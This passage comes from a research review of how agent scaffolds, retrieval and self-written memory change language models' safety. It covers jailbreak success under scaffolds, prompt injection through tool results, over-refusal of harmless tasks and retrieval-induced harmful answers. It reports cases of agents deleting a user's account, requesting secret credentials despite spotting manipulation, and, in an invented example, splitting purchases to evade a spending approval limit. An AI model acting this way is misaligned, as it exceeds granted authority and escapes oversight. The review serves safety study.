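DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72%. Those figures count the best of three attempts, which widens the gap, but the average rate for single answers also rose, from 1.3% to 50.0%. A difference of one or two requests could easily be chance. Because the effects vary so much between scaffolds, an average over them could hide the worst one.

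Greater competence does not explain the pattern. DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 less safe, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 62% to 28%. STELLA raised accuracy to 76% and left harmful answers about as frequent as before. AI judges decided which answers counted as harmful, though, so some of those answers may have been bad chemistry.

The zeros and small decreases in GPT-6-Luna's column don't establish that safety transferred, because explicit refusals fell from 46% of its answers to 9% with DrugAgent. Most of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful enough to meet the judges' threshold, and some may have been incomplete or wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to keep providing protection as models improve.

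An automated attack that repeatedly rewrote requests based on a model's earlier answers generally succeeded much more often against the agents than against the same models alone, including GPT-6-Luna. Disabling the tools in two of the scaffolds, or the memory in one, changed its results only slightly. Tool access alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of safety there, and the scaffolds' instructions or repeated calls to the model may matter more. Lee and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

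### Harm that depends on permission

Most of these tests measure whether a model refuses. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong thing to measure for agents, because the harm an agent does is "different in kind" from the harm in a text. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a reader can judge it from the text alone. But nobody can tell whether buying the £41 ticket is harmful from the agent's purchase request alone. The purchase is right if the traveller asked for a ticket, but it misuses their money if they asked only for a list of fares.

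Let $\text{auth}(a)$ be the authority that an action $a$ uses, and $A$ the authority that the user granted. The agent oversteps when

$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A.$$

Li and Zhao also count an action as harmful when it follows an instruction from an untrusted source, such as a web page, instead of the user's wishes. They consider refusal too crude for these problems because it blocks the whole task, which the agent should usually do within its limits. They conclude that training can't put this kind of safety into a model's weights, and that software outside the model should instead compare each action with what the user has allowed.

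They cite three lines of evidence. First, models trained to reject malicious instructions learn surface features of the wording, so that a single token associated with attacks raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. Second, this training can make agents fail at harmless tasks without protecting them from attacks. Models trained this way failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. One also deleted a user's account in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as routine testing, which the original model refused to do. Third, models without such training used only the authority they needed from start to finish in fewer than 15% of requests, even without an attack.

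Part of this argument is certainly right. If two users have granted different permissions but the scaffold builds the same context $c$ for both, the model has the same output distribution $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, and so the same probability of buying the ticket, in both cases. Training can't make it reliably buy for one user and reliably hold back for the other, although it could learn to ask both what they want.

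But Li and Zhao also claim that the text the model receives doesn't include the user's permission, when it often does. The £60 limit in the booking agent's prompt defines what the agent is authorised to spend, and a model can learn to respect it. GPT-5.2 improved when it was prompted to check for authorisation, which also suggests that models can take permission into account. The distinction between harmful text and harmful action isn't very sharp either. Li and Zhao list leaked secrets among the harms that lie in the text, but whether a message leaks a secret depends on who is entitled to know it.

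#### A scaffold with a way to refuse

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusal can still be useful in an agent. In its framework, MOSAIC, the model writes a plan, can then write an explicit safety check, and either acts or calls a tool that refuses the task and ends the run. With this scaffold and no further training, the refusal rate on harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 0% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 91% for GPT-5.

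The comparison agents had no refusal mechanism, so the starting point of zero makes the improvement look larger than it was. Even without one, GPT-5 did fairly little harm. Its average harm score fell from 0.11 to 0.06, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.31 to 0.07. The scaffold also made the agents refuse more harmless tasks, with refusals rising from none to 19% for GPT-4o and from none to 24% for GPT-5.

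The safety check, and not just the refusal tool, seems to matter. Agarwal and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, both with the tool. The version with the explicit check refused 87% of harmful tasks, and the version without it refused 59%. The full method did not make every model more cautious. After training, Phi-4 refused fewer harmless tasks (19%, down from 43%), but also fewer harmful ones (88%, down from 94%).

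These results are consistent with the point about permission. AgentHarm's harmful tasks, such as fraud and harassment, are wrong whoever asks for them, so a model can recognise them from the request. The results also show that an agent needs to be able to refuse some tasks completely, and that a scaffold can help it do so.

MOSAIC's results on hidden instructions are closer to what Li and Zhao had in mind. GPT-4o followed malicious instructions in tool results 67% of the time without the scaffold and 27% of the time with it. But those instructions were always unrelated to the user's task and used the same commanding phrase. GPT-4o may have simply reacted to suspicious wording without learning from the scaffold which sources to trust, and that habit would fail against a more natural request.

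Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment included the outside control that Li and Zhao recommend. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software, but with the neutral prompt, the share of runs that exposed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

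An agent that relies on access controls to stop improper requests depends on those controls being there. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it in its written reasoning but requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The software blocked the requests. A third of the experiment's runs had no such software, and the same requests would have succeeded there.

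## A pre-registered test of three scaffolds on six models

The tool-use studies mostly tested whether models refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether a model's scores on ordinary safety benchmarks change when it runs inside a scaffold. He compared direct calls with three scaffolds, and the October 2026 revision covers 60,112 scored answers. He publicly registered his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

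The six models, all in their February 2026 versions, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ tests for social bias with 800 questions about short passages. Some passages mention two people but leave unclear which of them did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the 500 sycophancy items, a user states their views and then asks for an opinion. The model passes if it doesn't just side with the user.

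The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench. It has 125 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer, many of which sound harmful. Another model judged the replies to these requests, while a program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice tests.

In the ReAct scaffold, the model can write a thought, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. Its only tools are a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad, and 24% of the recorded runs include a tool call.

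In the multi-agent scaffold, one agent answers and a second agent, which is the same model called again with a critic's instructions, checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first agent may then revise its answer once.

In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls (workers) each answer one sub-question without receiving the original question. A last call receives the original question and the workers' answers, and chooses the final answer.

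### Small averages and one large loss

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce was 7.3 points below direct calls, which is about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

A study can miss a difference because it has too little data, so Gringras also tested for equivalence. He decided in advance that a change of less than 2 percentage points would be too small to affect deployment decisions. A scaffold counts as equivalent to direct calls only if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lies entirely within that margin. The interval runs from −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and from −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both pass.

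The effects on single benchmarks are often larger. This table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve effects meet the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold's average is close to zero because its loss on BBQ roughly cancels its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. The published figures imply an average gain of about 2 points if BBQ is excluded. The equivalence result therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks as well as the scaffold.

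The multi-agent scaffold seems to have lowered BBQ accuracy by making the models too cautious. When the passage gave the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, and when it didn't, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the reviewing instructions. With minimal instructions, no model's BBQ accuracy moved by more than 4 points. With instructions to look aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. A scaffold's prompts can therefore matter more than its structure, and a developer can infer little about its effect on safety from a label such as "multi-agent".

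The map-reduce gain on XSTest/OR-Bench isn't clearly an improvement in safety either. Because three-quarters of the items are harmless, a model that never refused anything would score 75%, slightly above the 74.5% average for direct calls. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's rate of refusing harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

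### How the answer options disappear

Map-reduce lowered scores mostly on TruthfulQA and BBQ. To find out why, Gringras recorded every call in 150 map-reduce runs with three of the models. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. They appeared again in 75 inputs to the final call, which receives the original question.

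An invented example shows how this could produce a biased answer. A passage mentions that an older and a younger colleague both tried new software, and the question is which of them struggled with it. The options are the older colleague, the younger one and "can't be determined". The splitting step might produce the sub-question "Who is more likely to struggle with new software?" A worker that receives only this sentence can't check the passage and isn't given the option "can't be determined", so it may well name the older colleague. The final call then receives this confident wrong answer and may adopt it.

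DeepSeek's results fit this pattern. Its rate of biased answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions rose from 2.7% with direct calls to 28.9% with map-reduce.

Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered the same 200 questions, half from TruthfulQA and half from BBQ. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
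|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, the change recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or 60%. This is good evidence that the missing options caused much of the loss, though the added note may also have helped. The figure for GPT-5.2 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4% to 67%. The workers still received only their own sub-questions and the options, so other missing parts of the question may account for some of the remaining loss.

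Removing multiple-choice options doesn't in itself make answers less safe. In another experiment, five models answered matched questions with and without the options. Without them, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. Part of this rise may come from the scoring, because a model judged the free answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones.

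Extra calls and longer reasoning don't seem to be the cause either. When three workers each received the whole multiple-choice question, the combined answers were correct or safe 772 times out of 1,100, exactly as often as with direct calls. Prompting models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. The trouble probably comes from having workers give free-form answers to fragments of a question, then having a final call match those answers to options the workers never received.

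### Why scaffold type explains so little of the variation

Scaffold type accounts for 0.5% of the variation between single answers in Gringras's results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Most of this variation comes from differences between questions, so the small share for scaffold type does not mean that scaffolds hardly matter.

Each answer scores 1 or 0. If a proportion $p$ of them is safe, their variance is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.194 here because the average of the four set-ups is 73.7%. The variance of the four set-ups' averages is about 0.0009, so the scaffold's share is roughly

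$$\frac{0.0009}{0.194} \approx 0.5\%.$$

A scaffold can therefore cause one extra failure in every 14 answers and still account for very little of the total variation. The 11% share for harnesses on Harness-Bench isn't comparable, because it was calculated from average scores, and averaging removes the variation between individual questions.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel in the pooled score. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce raised that score by 0.4 points. But Opus resisted siding with the user in 49.0% of answers with direct calls and 32.2% with map-reduce, a fall of 16.8 points, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models in Gringras's comparison each changed by less than 5 points.

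With map-reduce, both models resisted siding with the user close to 30% of the time, so the scaffold may have weakened whatever tendency each had before. A sub-question that leaves out the user's politics gives a worker no opinion to agree with. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions for 50% of the items, and Llama's did so for 26%. Llama resisted siding with the user 36% of the time when its sub-questions left these out and 12% when they included them. The figures for Opus were 46% and 19%.

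Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the data, and the items that led models to mention politics may have been harder to resist anyway. The final call also receives the user's views in every case. The explanation is plausible, but a proper test would deliberately remove the user's opinions from the sub-questions.

He also estimated how reliably an overall safety score would rank models if someone chose different benchmarks and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. Five models are too few to show whether such a score is dependable or nearly useless.

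### Limits of the study

Every test ended in text, and none of the scaffolds could spend money, send a message or delete a file. None used retrieval or a memory that lasted between tasks. Gringras acknowledges that his version of ReAct is closer to a prompt for step-by-step reasoning than to a working agent. He also describes bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusal as proxies for safety, and he did not test whether the models would help with weapons, cyberattacks or deception.

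The study has one author, who built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Small choices about how to format a prompt or read an answer could favour a model, and their effect can be large. In a side experiment, a bug made the scoring program sometimes read the word "I" at the start of a sentence as answer option I. This helped create a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks, which shrank to 15 points when the bug was fixed.

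Leaving Opus out of the main analysis reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small losses from the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on Opus's scores, but removing them doesn't correct for any effect Opus had on how the software runs the other models. Gringras has released the code and calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

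### Whether questionnaire answers predict what agents do

The multiple-choice benchmarks resemble what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call questionnaire-style assessments. These give a model a short description, often with a few possible answers, and treat its response as evidence of how it would behave. In one example, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose a child to something lethal or keep the child safe. They argue that such answers are unlikely to predict an agent's behaviour because of the four differences mentioned earlier, in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

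A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's contrasting example, an agent receives lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip, along with an email that mentions its replacement among other things. They note that even irrelevant changes in wording can alter a model's answers. Gringras's data support this part of the argument most clearly, since removing the options from the workers' inputs made a large difference. But his inputs were still short and tidy compared with an agent's.

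On outputs, they contrast choosing from a short list with building a complex action out of many small steps, each of which may look harmless. Gringras's data offer only an indirect test, because no answer led to an action, but they show that the form of the answer can change which model looks safest. On matched sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57% and Opus 42% when both had options, but Opus scored 75% and GPT-5.2 60% when they answered freely. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice scores would have picked GPT-5.2, the more sycophantic model for ordinary conversation.

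An agent also interacts with its surroundings over many steps, and a danger may become apparent only late. Gringras's data contain almost no evidence about this, because most ReAct runs never called a tool and no tool reached anything outside the prompt.

The last difference is that a scaffold can add planning, memory and prompts that tell the model to reason. In the study, longer reasoning barely changed most models' scores, but instructions to review an answer for bias changed some models' scores a great deal. The study didn't test memory.

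Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that questionnaires are "essentially invalid" as measures of broad traits such as safety, though they allow that questionnaires may be suitable for measuring narrow risks in chat. Their conclusion seems somewhat too strong. By their own comparison with psychology, a questionnaire about extraversion is useful if its scores correlate with extraverted behaviour, even if people don't behave exactly as they answer.

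By that standard, the direct scores in Gringras's study were partly informative. Of the five models with results on all four benchmarks, Opus had the highest overall score in every set-up. But its lead over the next model shrank from 11.8 points with direct calls to 1.8 with map-reduce, and the other four models changed rank. Chat behaviour also seems weakly connected to tool use, since models were less likely to make an unsafe tool call for a request they had refused in chat.

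Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider two reasons why a questionnaire might work despite the differences. A model might respond to a description as it would to the real situation, or it might be able to predict its own behaviour. They doubt the first because models can often distinguish tests from real use, and the second because the data for a model's original training can't include its own behaviour. They acknowledge some evidence that models can predict their own answers after further training. They call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

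They also suggest checking whether a safety test works by training models to have a known dangerous tendency, then seeing whether the test detects it across different scaffolds and situations. This would be more convincing than showing that average scores stay the same, because a test that measures nothing relevant could also give stable averages.

### Small effects here and large effects with tools

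Gringras found that two of his three scaffolds barely changed the average. Gupta and colleagues found that a model with tools made unsafe calls on up to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things.

The most important difference is probably the choice of test items. Only 125 of Gringras's 2,617 items are harmful requests that a model should refuse. A scaffold that reduced refusals of these by 40 percentage points and changed nothing else would have lowered the pooled score by only 1.9 points, within the 2-point margin. ReAct's one large loss was on the benchmark that contains these requests, but that benchmark's combined score doesn't show whether the models refused too few harmful requests or too many harmless ones.

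Another difference is that Gupta and colleagues count only changes for the worse, while Gringras averages all changes, so improvements can offset declines. In his data, 14.8% of paired answers differed between a scaffold and a direct call, even though the average changes were small.

Gupta and colleagues' results also look less uniform when we count changes in both directions. Three of their five models made unsafe tool calls on a smaller share of harmful requests than they had failed to refuse in chat. This is partly because the models often called no tool, so it isn't evidence that tools made them safer.

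*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change tools make to how models refuse was already present when a tool was available, before any instruction to act. Gringras's direct, multi-agent and map-reduce set-ups had no external tools, and ReAct's calculator, text search and scratchpad gave a model little opportunity to do harm.

Scoring only text can also miss harmful actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open models with plain harmful requests and found that 33.6% of their harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. A text-only test would count those replies as safe.

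Researchers could separate these explanations by giving Gringras's six models the same harmful requests in three set-ups: direct calls, his ReAct scaffold with its calculator, text search and scratchpad, and the same scaffold with tools that could carry out the requests. They would need to score both the text and the tool calls. If refusals fell only in the third set-up, the added tools would be the main cause. If refusals fell just as much in the second, his small averages would be due more to the small number of harmful requests in the benchmarks.

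## Adding retrieved documents to a model

None of Gringras's scaffolds used retrieval, which many agents rely on. Retrieval is a good test of the 2023 dispute because its simplest form changes so little. The scaffold only adds text to the model's input, and the model keeps its weights and gets no tool that acts on the world. Several studies have found that even this can make a model less safe.

### How software selects documents

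Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A network called an encoder turned each passage $z$ into a list of numbers, $d(z)$, which they stored. When a question $x$ arrives, a second encoder turns it into a list of the same length, $q(x)$. The software scores each passage by the inner product $d(z)\cdot q(x)$, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It joins the text of the highest-scoring passages to the question and gives both to the model.

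Suppose someone asks the booking agent how much they can spend on a train without approval. In this invented example, the lists have only two numbers, the question becomes (2, 1), and the employer's handbook has three passages.

| Passage | Its numbers | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares above £60 need a manager's approval | (1, 1) | 3 | 73% |
| Staff travel by rail in standard class | (1, 0) | 2 | 27% |
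| The canteen closes at 3 pm | (−1, 2) | 0 | not selected |

If the software keeps the top two, the model never receives the passage about the canteen. To turn the remaining scores into probabilities, the software raises $e$ to the power of each score, which gives 20.1 and 7.4, and divides each result by their total.

The characters in Smallville chose memories by combining a similar measure of relevance with recency and importance. Some systems, such as those using the common method BM25, score passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words, and use no encoders.

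Lewis and colleagues write the probability of an answer $y$ as a sum over the selected passages:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the chance of retrieving a passage, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the chance that the model gives the answer when it has that passage. If the model answers "£60" with probability 0.9 given the first passage and 0.1 given the second, the total probability of that answer is $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.1 \approx 0.68$.

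Many systems now put all the selected passages, $D$, into the context window together, so the sum reduces to $p_\theta(y \mid x, D)$. In either version, if the model is fixed and receives the documents in its prompt, it is the same function $p_\theta$ that answers questions without retrieval, and only its input differs. This doesn't apply to Lewis and colleagues' system, because they also trained the model that wrote the answers.

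A model given retrieved documents can still produce answers that are not in them. On one set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably because the model had learned it in training. This ability is useful for factual questions, but it becomes a problem when the model has learned something harmful.

### Retrieval and a very long window

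Gwern saw no "real distinction" between retrieval and a very large context window. This view has some mathematical support. A transformer's attention step compares lists of numbers by their inner products and turns the results into weights, and a retriever does something similar once, before the model runs.

But attention can draw on anything in the window, and the network recomputes the attention weights in every layer and for every new token. A retriever leaves out everything below its cut-off. Suppose the traveller asks how many of last year's 200 trips cost more than £60. A model could count them with all 200 receipts in its window, but not with only the five most relevant.

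According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), long context windows work better than retrieval when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval works better when the evidence is sparse, provided that it finds the right passages. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that long windows are generally more accurate but cost much more. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes windows of up to about a million tokens, which would hold less than a two-thousandth of the 2.1 billion words in Lewis and colleagues' passages.

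So a model with retrieval won't always behave like one with the whole collection in its context window, and Gwern's claim is wrong if he meant that it would. The difference also matters for safety, because a retriever selects text that resembles the request. If the request is harmful, much of the added text will be about the harmful topic, whereas most of a large general collection would be unrelated to it.

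### Why an unchanged function can be less safe

Let $u_\theta(c)$ be the probability that a model gives an unsafe answer to a context $c$. A safety test estimates the average of this probability over some collection of contexts $P$:

$$U(P) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\,[\,u_\theta(c)\,].$$

Retrieval changes $P$ but not $u_\theta$, and in that sense the model is still the same. But a low average for bare questions doesn't guarantee a low average for questions that follow several paragraphs of an encyclopedia, so a developer needs to know $U(P)$ for the inputs that the finished system will receive.

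Adding retrieved documents can make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) studies how harmful passages in the context can make a model refuse harmless questions.

### Harmful questions with and without Wikipedia

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, measured how adding retrieved documents changed the safety of 11 models' answers to 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question without documents and again with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. The prompt without documents told the model to use only its own knowledge, and the prompt with documents told it to use only those, but the wording was otherwise nearly the same. A third prompt, which allowed both sources, gave nearly the same results as the documents-only prompt. A separate model, Llama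 Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe.

Eight of the 11 models became much less safe with documents. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Unsafe documents would be the most obvious cause, so An and colleagues had two models check the documents and reviewed a sample by hand. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models, split by whether the documents for a question were safe in this sense.

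| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, though the effect may be smaller than the last column suggests. Most of the unsafe documents concerned malware, and questions about malware may differ from the rest. Unsafe documents were also rare, and about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after safe documents.

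In one case, Llama-3-8B was asked for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase. It refused when it had no documents, but wrote the guide when its context window contained retrieved paragraphs. These covered the history of car chases, a legal dispute, a fugitive and, through a chance match of words, Second World War fighter aircraft. Only one point in the guide came from the documents, and it made little sense, since it recommended a GPS tracker that police use to follow cars. The model supplied the rest itself, although the prompt told it to use only the documents.

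Models that were safer without documents were mostly also safer with them. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. But testing without documents is less useful to a developer choosing among the safest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B were tied at 0.3% without documents, while their published rates imply overall figures of about 1%, 9% and 9% with them.

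### A retest that controls the documents

An and colleagues used whatever BM25 found, so the topic, the length and the presence of an answer all varied together. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions, each answered at least in part by a particular Wikipedia article. They asked every model each question in four conditions: with no documents, with that article, with articles on the same topic that did not answer the question, and with random articles on subjects such as birds and gardening.

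An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it. All five models gave harmful answers most often when they had the article containing the answer. The articles were ordinary Wikipedia pages, so this can happen without an attacker planting anything.

On-topic articles without the answer had a much weaker effect. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher but still very low, and only Qwen-2.5-7B's rate clearly rose. All five models were safest with random articles.

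Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often a response conveyed the specific harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
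| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy and are higher than the rates of harm. The judges did not flag some accurate responses as harmful, such as descriptions of historical events. A response can also be harmful without giving the expected answer, which may be why Qwen's accuracy barely rose with on-topic articles even though its rate of harmful answers rose.

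The retest confirms that a model that is safe without documents may be unsafe with them, and that safe documents can make some models less safe. But it suggests that the second effect is less general than An and colleagues' results implied. The type of question may explain part of the difference. An and colleagues included requests to write guides and speeches, for which a model can invent the content. The retest excluded requests to generate harmful material and used factual questions, so a model told to use only the documents could reply that they didn't contain the answer.

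Adding documents also changed part of the models' safety ranking. Phi and Llama were the two safest models both with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third safest without documents to least safe when given either the answer or on-topic articles.

### Which explanations the experiments separate

Harmful information in the documents clearly matters, since every model in the retest was least safe when its context window contained the harmful answer. But it can't be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues found large increases even with documents that contained no harmful answer.

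A model that uses documents poorly can look safer than it is. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by retrieval in An and colleagues' study, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, and it answered only 42.5% correctly. Its low rate of harm seems to come from failing at the task. All five models in the retest used documents well, scoring between 82% and 92% on harmless questions when they had the answer, so a lack of skill can't explain their differences. The more skilled models tended to give fewer correct harmful answers. The correlation was −0.70, but with only five models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five.

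The evidence on length is mixed. An and colleagues found that a single document could change a model's behaviour and that more documents made unsafe answers more likely. But the extra documents were also relevant to the request, so the amount of relevant material increased along with the length. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (*Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, 2025) also found that one document was enough to make an agent built on Llama 3.2 refuse less often, but adding many more made little further difference.

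Random articles make the input longer without adding anything about the topic, and they made the models in the retest safer. This is evidence against length alone as the explanation, but the test has two flaws. The random articles in the published example were much shorter than the on-topic ones, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the documents, so it could decline because they were about something else. When Phi had no documents, it refused a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. With random articles, it replied that the articles were about gardening and did not mention the subject. Both responses count as safe, but only the refusal without documents shows that the model recognised the danger. A better test would match the lengths and allow the model to use its own knowledge.

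Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieval changes the model's task from judging the request to summarising sources, or that instructions to retrieve and answer compete with its safety training. Their agents received new instructions along with the documents, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, came closer to doing so. They gave eight open models a tool for fetching web pages and rated their responses to harmful requests from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a page on the topic and 1.72 with an unrelated page. The models had the same instruction to fetch a page and answer from it whether the page was on topic or unrelated, so the instruction alone can't explain the increase with on-topic pages.

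Even pages against the request, such as safety warnings, raised the average to 2.25. Removing topic-specific words from a page restored refusals, although the page was still against the request. Summarising the pages did not remove the effect. The harmful details were often not on the page, so they must have come from the model. Nawal and colleagues think that text about a dangerous subject brings out information about it that the model already contains.

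That explanation fits some models much better than others. With opposing pages, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Gemma-3-12B's stayed almost the same, at 1.97 compared with 2.02. The retest found the same contrast between these two models with different questions and documents, so the contrast is unlikely to be an accident of either study. The increase was below 0.1 for three of the six commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested.

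How a page reaches the model also affects the average. It was 2.66 when the model fetched pages in response to the harmful request, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same pages into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page in an earlier turn, before it received the request. A model that fetches a page in response to a harmful request has already begun to carry out the request, and its own tool call is now part of its input. This may make refusal less likely, much as a reply that opens by agreeing to help tends to continue that way.

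When Nawal and colleagues ran the filter Llama Guard 3 on the retrieved pages alone, it left three-quarters of them unflagged. When it received the request and the page together, it flagged 86% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But when they replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarize the same page, it flagged only 35%. The filter was mostly reacting to the request, so it would give much less protection to an agent that finds the same pages during an innocent-looking task.

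## Memory that the agent writes for itself

In the retrieval studies, models read from Wikipedia, but their harmful answers did not change it. Many agents also write to the store they read from, so what an agent did last week can become part of its input today. Its behaviour can then change while its weights stay fixed, so a safety test from its first day may no longer describe how it behaves a month later.

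### How a stored shortcut spreads

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow. After each task $i$, a rule updates one or more of these parts, using the record of what the agent did, $\tau_i$, and the feedback it received, $r_i$. If only the memory changes, the rule is

$$\text{mem}_{i+1} = F(\text{mem}_i, \tau_i, r_i).$$

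The record $\tau_i$ depends on the notes $\text{mem}_i$, because the scaffold copied them into the model's context before the agent acted. The agent's past behaviour therefore affects its next behaviour through its notes.

An invented example shows how a habit can grow in this way. Suppose the booking agent's £60 limit is only text in its prompt, and a journey costs £90. The agent can ask a manager for approval, or avoid asking by buying two £45 tickets. With no notes on the subject, it splits the journey in 10% of such bookings. Each time it does, the traveller is pleased and the agent saves a note that splitting avoids delays. Suppose also that each note doubles the odds of splitting next time.

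| Notes saved | Odds of splitting | Chance of splitting | Average bookings until the next split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% | 2.1 |
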